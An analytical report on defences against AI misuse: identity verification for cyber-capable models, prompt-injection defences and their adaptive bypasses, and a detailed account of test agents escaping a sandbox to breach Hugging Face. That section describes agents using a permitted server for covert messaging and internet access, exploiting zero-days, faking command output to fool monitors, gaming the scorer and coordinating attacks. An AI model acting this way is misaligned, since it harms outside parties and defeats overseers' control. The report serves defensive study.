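*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the general case for checking users, with biology as the main example. Someone designing a vaccine and someone trying to help a virus escape immunity might both ask which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Refusing such questions fails the vaccine designer, but if the developer allows them, an attacker can split a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary ones.

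Trained refusals and classifiers can use context, but only from the conversation, which the attacker writes. An identity check, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate comes from outside the conversation and is harder to fabricate. Wybitul therefore proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a verification requirement for each. A classifier would identify the category of an answer as the model produced it, and a separate system would check whether the user had the required credentials. Users without them would get a refusal by default and be told which verification was missing.

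If developers require identity verification only for requests they would otherwise refuse, it can only help honest users, according to Wybitul. Requiring it for answers that are now freely available would burden those users. The paper estimates that 0.85% of queries would be affected in the extreme case where every question related to pathogens required verification. Commercial identity checks cost the developer a one-time fee of less than $2 per user.

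The proposal still depends on a classifier. If an attacker disguises a request so that the classifier misses its category, no credential check takes place. To address this, Wybitul suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module of the model, so that an attacker who avoided activating a module would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Wybitul calls this method entirely theoretical.

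The claim that verification does not reduce safety is also doubtful. Verified access gives attackers a second way to get a forbidden answer, because they can use a forged, stolen or borrowed identity instead of a jailbreak. Wybitul assumes that developers can make the requirements strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, but gives no data on how often forgeries pass. Confirming a user's real name also does not reveal their motive. According to the paper, basic identity checks would serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators, which makes them part of detection and response.

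Hacking knowledge may be harder to restrict than virology knowledge, because security questions overlap with everyday programming. Some harmful knowledge may also consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work needs, a limitation that Wybitul acknowledges.

### From fifty partners to open applications

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

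OpenAI chose to widen access while checking users more. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how the company added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had launched earlier that year, so that users who passed stronger verification could use more capable tools. In August, OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for simulated attacks.

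Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October, it opened three tiers of access to applicants, all of which include Mythos models with safeguards adjusted to the tier (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier, Specialized Access, without a new review for current models. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which includes a newer Mythos model than the one Anthropic reserved for about 50 organisations in April.

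The table compares the two programmes as they stood in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to selected Daybreak Red customers | Individuals for Defense Access only. Organisations for Defense, Red Team (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) |
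| What is checked | Government ID, business details, intended work, risk | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, business registration, security controls. Red Team applicants must also prove their security work, and the US government helps review Specialized applicants |
| What approval unlocks | Blue: code review, malware analysis, incident response. Red: simulated attacks and exploit development | Defense: malware analysis, confirming flaws. Red Team: penetration testing, exploit development. Specialized: tests of systems such as power grids |
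| What is monitored | Other safeguards stay on, and approval does not exempt a customer from data retention | Retained prompts and answers, with human review of automated flags by default |
| How access ends | OpenAI can suspend or terminate it without a refund | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time |

Approval lowers the safeguards without removing them. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that even users in OpenAI's top tier could not get GPT-5.5-Cyber to steal credentials or write malware. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

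A wrongly approved customer could still do a lot of damage. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Each flaw could let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it.

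Anthropic also lets customers use Mythos without prompting it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scanning product in which the model examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This is hard enforcement because the customer has no way to request an exploit. The list could still help an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so it matters whether customers own the code they scan.

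### Four parts of an identity check

A complete check establishes that a person exists, that the account is linked to that person, and that the person is authorized to do the work. The developer's servers must then enforce the access decision at each request.

Requiring evidence that a person exists adds friction, because the program or reviewer judging whether a document and a face are genuine will accept some forgeries. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which slows down one person but not an operator submitting many identities in parallel. If a convincing false identity cost $500 and one in ten passed, each accepted identity would cost $5,000 on average.

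If each identity cost $5,000, bans on ordinary accounts would be much more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker used up 51 accounts for each success, so the identities would add $255,000 to the cost of each one. But vetted access lowers the safeguards from the first request, so a fraudster may need only one approved account to get a useful exploit, and the $5,000 would be close to the full cost of getting access.

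Providers can tie an account much more firmly to a person. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to use phishing-resistant login, which is hard enforcement against fake login pages. Defense Access customers have until 15 December 2026 to adopt it and stop using long-lived API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model. Until then, their keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. These measures don't stop an authorised employee from running a request for a friend, or malware from using a computer after its owner has logged in.

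People can also gain access through a vetted organisation's contractors and suppliers without being vetted themselves. News reports in April 2026 said that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. If the reports are right, careful selection of Glasswing partners could not have prevented this, because the outsiders never had to pass the selection. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict how approved organisations share their access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* rules out resale and use by outside customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm builds on its access.

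Authority to do the work is the hardest part to verify. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, employees who attack their own organisation's systems to test them, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation comes from the applicant. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should help when an agent strays from its instructions, but a dishonest user can state a false scope.

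Some of the supporting evidence is becoming easier to acquire. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team review with a recent CVE credit, a public acknowledgement that it found a particular software flaw. A credit was good evidence of a serious security firm when finding flaws took scarce expertise, but a front company could now use a public model to look for flaws. Anthropic's alternative for smaller firms includes a business registration at least a year old. A model cannot shorten that wait, although a patient operator can register companies in advance.

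Once Anthropic or OpenAI has approved an account, the company's servers can enforce that decision as a fixed rule. No prompt can move a customer from Defense Access to Red Team Access. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But a classifier still has to decide whether each request falls within the customer's tier, so a Defense Access user might use a jailbreak to get help with work reserved for red teams. Although the access rule is hard enforcement, it depends on vetting users and classifying requests, which are both forms of friction.

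### Forged, stolen and borrowed identities

Official evidence shows that organised groups defeat identity checks, though it gives no failure rate for checks like these. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, especially false identity documents that criminals used to get past verification.

A North Korean employment scheme is closer to the problem of vetted access. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that the scheme's members had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States received the employers' laptops and kept them running so workers abroad could log in. The identities were real and the computers belonged to the companies, so checking either would have found nothing wrong.

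Anthropic's higher tiers require background checks and organisation-controlled devices, and this scheme could have defeated both. An approved firm could have hired such a worker. Limiting Red Team Access to a named team of at most 75 people gives an attacker fewer employees to impersonate or recruit, and makes unusual activity easier to trace to an individual.

### Who gets left out

Strict checks also reject honest people. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check run by OpenAI's contractor, Persona, but still being told the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. This is a single complaint, but it shows that two developers can reach opposite decisions about the same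 applicant.

Anthropic's tiers also exclude some people by design. Individuals cannot apply for exploit development access, so a skilled independent researcher gets less access than a junior employee on an approved red team. An October version of Anthropic's rules lists other grounds for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that a government could compel access or that military, intelligence or police customers would repurpose the model's abilities. These concerns are reasonable, but they count against applicants because of where they work or whom they serve. Wybitul warns that certificates available only in some countries would shut out researchers elsewhere, and recommends manual review for them.

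### Privacy and accountability

Verification ties real names to requests, and security requests are unusually sensitive. A penetration tester's prompts may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, so an intruder who stole the AI developer's records would learn where to attack. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos data adds to that risk. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a plan to run automated monitoring on records kept on the customer's own infrastructure. Meanwhile, some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention, which protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with fewer records to examine if one of their employees misuses the model.

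Identity records can also make enforcement more precise. In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut down two models worldwide partly because it could not sort users by nationality. Passports show nationality, but Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which usually do not.

After misuse, a verified name gives the developer and the police someone to pursue. OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. False information on the application is a breach of contract, and if third parties bring claims over misuse of the credentials, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs without the usual cap on liability. Those terms give an established security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose. If the attacker used a stolen identity, the name in the records is that of the person it was stolen from.

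Closing a user's account does not take away a working exploit the user has already obtained. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that identity checks cannot prevent all misuse, and says it uses them alongside its existing cyber safeguards.

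## Prompt injection: trained resistance and fixed permissions

Identity checks do not stop prompt injection, because the planted instructions come from an outsider and the agent carries them out with an honest user's access. Developers can filter out such instructions or train the model to ignore them. They can also limit what the agent can do after reading them.

### One email and three defences

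Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to send Priya, a colleague, the report she requested in her latest email. That email quotes a stranger's message, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the worker's private files to an outside address.

A model trained against prompt injection will usually ignore the order. A filter that screens the email first may remove the order or block the email. Both defences are friction, because the stranger can try another wording if the first one fails. The stranger can also open an account with the same product and test wordings on their own inbox beforehand.

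The developer can instead build the email tool to send files only to addresses the user has approved. A program outside the model checks the address, so the wording of the email makes no difference. This is hard enforcement against sending files to the stranger by email. It keeps data from leaking only if the agent has no other way to send data out and the approved destinations are safe. Claude Cowork's network filter relied on the false assumption that its approved destinations were safe. The rule also doesn't control which file the agent sends to Priya.

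### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

For eight of the twelve, they used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The fixed attack used the same standard text each time. In the adaptive search, a language model rewrote the planted text in response to feedback, for up to 800 attempts. The table gives results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

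| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by its source) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after outside text) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
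| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign (model trained to ignore planted orders) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The median covers only cases where the search succeeded, and in those cases most of the defences barely increased the number of attempts it needed. PIGuard raised the median the most, from 13 attempts to 46, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

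The other four defences also failed. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, but attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading suspicious material.

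More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, but hundreds of contestants could keep submitting until one worked. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model.

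Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their search also used the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with fewer resources, who learns only whether a planted text worked and has six rounds to improve it. Even so, attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time, up from 0% with the fixed text.

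Some models resist prompt injection much better than others without any added defence. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini withstood the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Anthropic later reported much lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a different test, though those rates also rose with repeated attempts.

### A fixed filter on answers

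Developers can also apply a fixed rule to what the model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, including a login token, and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages per round and built on the most successful ones. The researchers tested nine configurations, one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

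Five defences used alone relied in some way on a model's judgment, and all of them failed within 300 rounds. Screening the user's messages failed after 39 rounds, putting security rules in the chatbot's instructions after 49, marking user messages as data after 84, ranking instructions by priority after 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the instructions after 277. None had fully failed after 25 rounds (250 attacks), so a tester who stopped there would have overrated all of them.

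The two configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would make 30,000.

But the test could hardly have found a leak, because the scoring program looked for almost the same thing as the filter. An answer that gave a secret in encoded form would have passed the filter and scored zero, as if nothing had leaked. The result still shows that persuading the model cannot change what the filter blocks. A list of approved addresses leaves less room for evasion than this filter, because a secret can take many forms but an address is either on the list or not. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping the secrets out of the model's instructions, which removes the problem.

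Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, whose tools it recommends. The paper is too harsh on the defences it calls model-reliant. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained fragments of the instructions, but none of the scored leaks contained a secret. Layers of friction can therefore resist attacks for a long time. The attacks in this study came directly from a chat user, so they are only indirect evidence about orders hidden in email.

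### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies fixed rules to an agent's whole task. It builds on a proposal by the developer Simon Willison to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted material. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a similar email example. For the request about Priya's report, it would work as follows:

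1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches Priya's latest email, finds the name of the report, fetches that file and sends it to her.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model and asks for the name of the report. This model sees the hidden order but has no tools, so it can only return an answer.
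4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the answer inherits these restrictions.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in code. If a rule forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The labels and rules fix a weakness in Willison's original proposal. If the plan had taken Priya's address from the email, the hidden order could not have added a step, but it could have made the reading model return the stranger's address. The unchanged plan would then have sent the report there. CaMeL records that the address came from an untrusted email, so a rule can block the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a message containing secret material may go only to recipients on an approved list.

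### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that outside material cannot add a step to the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such material can still influence which planned branch the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false claim in an email that it is overdue could trigger the payment. The rules about labels add protection against misuse of data, but only to the extent that they are correct.

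Rewording a planted instruction does not weaken this guarantee. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because the attack was certain to fail by design in most of their scenarios. Ma and colleagues tested it and found it the most effective of ten defences overall.

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats everything in its instructions as the user's words, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

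No attempt limit would have prevented this, because the system relied on a false assumption about the text's source. The researchers had switched off the rules about data. A fixed list of approved addresses would still have stopped the email, but a rule that trusts any address in an agent's instructions would not. Their repair passes outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair.

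### The cost in completed tasks

An agent running CaMeL completes fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Kairos* (2026) found that with CaMeL's data rules switched on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed about 40% of ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

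All three papers come from researchers with competing designs, and the results depend on how they adapted CaMeL and which models they used. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks in the original evaluation as comparatively modest. They also found that the drop from their own extension tended to shrink as models became more capable, so newer planning models may recover some of the lost tasks.

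Part of the drawback comes from the separation itself, because the planning model cannot base its plans on information it is not allowed to see. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. This lets anyone who can edit the page choose the agent's actions. The agent cannot do the job without following the list, which exposes it to planted instructions. Filters also perform worst on such requests. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks on the PIGuard filter succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the action open, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything.

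CaMeL checks its rules as the plan runs, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the entire plan before the agent uses any tool. If the plan could break a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can write a new one. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to consider paths through the plan that would never run.

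### Protected actions and unprotected answers

An outsider who cannot make the agent act may still be able to change what it tells the user. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, measured these two risks separately. The design ranks inputs by source, with the operator's instructions most trusted, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A fixed program outside the model uses only sufficiently trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and whether to allow an action. The model tries to strip commands from the less trusted material before writing the answer.

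The part that controls actions comes with a proof. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs, found none in which an untrusted source could change the operation or authorise an action, and proved that the result extends to longer chains of inputs. Adaptive attackers also failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action, but that alone would be weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The proof is much stronger evidence, provided that the fixed program has no defects and the system labels each source correctly.

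In tests, the defence only partly protected the model's answers. It stopped 94% of fixed attacks, compared with 27% for the unprotected model. Against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts per scenario, the defence stopped 87% of attacks. In one failure, the operator told the model to summarise the relationship between two characters, but it followed an instruction in planted text and wrote a haiku. These rates come from small samples on one 26-billion-parameter model, and the 87% is based on only 30 scenarios.

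Unlike a haiku, a false summary may cause harm. If the office worker asks what Priya's email says, planted text might make the assistant report that she has approved a payment. The worker may then make the payment themselves, even though the assistant has taken no forbidden action.

### A permitted purchase of the wrong product

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found the same weakness in automated shopping. They studied AP2, Google's protocol for agents that pay on a user's behalf. AP2 produces signed records of the user's request, the shopping cart and the payment. According to its security document, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible," and the protocol relies on limits to contain the damage.

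The researchers put three kinds of text into product descriptions. An order to look up another customer's payment details worked 90% of the time on a small Gemini model, and an order to alter the cart worked 56% of the time. On that model's successor, a false claim about the products changed the agent's choice 73.3% of the time. One such claim was that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one.

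Fixed rules stopped both kinds of order without blocking any legitimate purchase in the tests. One rule ties each payment lookup to the customer's own session, and others compare the cart with the products and prices the shop displayed. But the rules accepted all 68 carts that resulted from the false claim, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

Here the model's own judgment matters most. The false claim worked in 41.1% of attempts against GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% against Claude Opus 5, which often checked availability with the shop or declined to recommend the more expensive product. Such judgment is friction, because a shop could keep rewriting its descriptions until one works. The protection can also be uneven. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version of the claim all eight times a researcher pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence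 in all 12 trials when it was on a web page.

### Approval prompts

When a rule cannot determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask the user. CaMeL does this when the assistant tries to write to an unfamiliar address. An approval prompt is hard enforcement in form, because the software will not act without a recorded click, which the model cannot forge, but the protection it gives depends on the user's judgment.

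*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared such a gate with a keyword filter in a small test. The filter let through 20% of fixed attacks and 83% after seven rounds of adaptation. The gate let through none, even though by then the attacks had made the model propose the harmful action in 83% of cases. No people took part, so the gate refused whenever there was no recorded approval. In a real product, many of those refusals would have been requests for a person's approval.

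Willison warns that people who face constant requests for approval may start saying yes to everything. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, which is consistent with this. But most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure how often users approve a harmful one.

A test of another gate, PPMF, cited by Yin, gives indirect evidence of what mistaken approvals would do. PPMF stopped every attack when its approval records were intact, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Careless approvals would probably weaken it in a similar way, because it cannot distinguish a careless click from a considered one. If a user wrongly approves one in ten harmful requests, independently each time, an attacker who can trigger 22 of them has about a 90% chance of getting at least one approved.

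Developers can reduce the number of confirmation prompts by asking only about unusual actions. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that asks the user to confirm when the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts. It also flagged all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one.

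The researchers acknowledge that the rule works only if users read the prompt. Even a careful reader could be misled if the agent justifies its choice with the shop's false claim that the cheaper product is no longer available. Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes unnecessary prompts without reducing protection. But if the rule treats any purchase within the budget as authorised, a dishonest shop can still steer the agent to the most expensive product the budget allows without the user seeing a prompt.

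## The sandbox failure behind OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. There were many agents, all running the same model and trying to pass a hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and no outsider had planted instructions for them, as happens in prompt injection. The incident provides the most detailed public record of what happens to hard enforcement when a capable model keeps looking for ways around it and its agents share whatever works.

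### The test environment

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' set of 898 exploit-building tasks. Each agent worked in its own container, with programming tools but no direct internet connection. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions and without the second model that reviews risky commands, so the sandbox was almost the only protection for outside systems.

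The sandbox had one deliberate opening. Some tasks require extra software packages, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents could install them through a server inside its research network. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies, so the containers did not have to contact public package sites themselves.

Two models took part in the breach. An internal research model carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though customers get it with its safeguards on.

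The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had already solved.

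### From shared notes to a breach

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not download. It spent a long time looking for another way to get them and tried, without success, to make the Artifactory server fetch them. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it if they had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board.

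The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the server | |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Used another flaw to become administrators of the server | |
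| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Received an alert and investigated, but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took the server offline and began rebuilding it |
| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
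| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement publicly |

The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for at most about 24 hours after the tests resumed. Early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but one succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July.

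Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

### How far the agents got

The agents began with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They then used previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run their own commands on its servers. They ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that do this processing, and gained full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories, production credentials and some private data. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than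 13 hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, or nearly five a minute, according to The Decoder.

Agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

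The breach did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce a valid answer for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers at once.

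### How each control failed

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which was allowed to connect. This exception let the agent get around the rule against direct internet access, much as an exception defeated Claude Cowork's network filter.

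OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for Artifactory. The login let them write files that other agents could read, so they could leave one another notes without exploiting a flaw. Separate containers were supposed to keep the agents from communicating, but OpenAI had not recognised that the shared server let them do so. METR points out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests after the July outage, but the agents built their next message board by creating folders and writing messages in the folder names. Giving each run its own server would have removed this way of communicating, but it would have been slower and more expensive.

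Agents found several zero-days in the permitted server, flaws unknown to anyone who could have fixed them. In early July OpenAI blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators and reported it to JFrog, but within days the agents found other ways to use the server to reach the internet. The server's software, Artifactory, is a large program with many functions, and OpenAI was relying on all of them being secure. After Mythos Preview's results in the spring, it was unwise to assume that of any complex program an agent could reach.

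Another defect, in the Linux kernel of the machine running Artifactory, had recently been disclosed. On 19 July, agents noticed it, adapted a published exploit and took over the machine. OpenAI could in principle have repaired this one in time, so slow maintenance was part of the failure.

The alert on 27 June led responders to trace the suspicious scanning to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. When the server failed in July, responders found unauthorised administrator accounts and repaired the damage they could see. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen signs of it in May.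 The leaders let the tests resume with the same impossible tasks and a shared server that agents could still write to.

The most damaging failure was therefore in detection and response. Halting the test on 27 June would have been hard enforcement, and it required only a rule that such an alert stops the test, not new technology. This account of the decisions comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation mainly covered what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the company's safeguards.

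OpenAI uses models to monitor the reasoning its other models write down before they act, but it did not run these monitors on the hacking tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because during its investigation of the incident OpenAI tuned the monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour.

The agents also worked on falsifying the evidence, developing a way to appear to run one command while running another. METR found such false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The attempts still support Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about records that an intruder might alter.

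### What the agents gained by sharing

METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents far more likely to complete a long attack. Suppose an escape takes four discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone makes all four about once in 100 million runs. With 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that any of them escapes is still only about 1 in 83,000. If they share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all four is over 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but the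 incident followed the same pattern. One agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them. Others used access to user accounts to gain access to servers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents later repeated an exploit that the research model had developed.

Greenblatt also describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Another agent took over from the board's founder and acted as a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted there.

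On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping a run therefore does not erase an attack's progress unless the operator also removes everything the run left behind.

The model's own restraint was a form of friction, and the group overcame it. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents called the attack unethical and left, or objected to particular tactics, but the attack could proceed without them.

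OpenAI found in later experiments that the standing instructions and software around ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack its test infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That would be a large improvement for a single agent, but if it applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen would still attack, and a single agent was enough to start the board.

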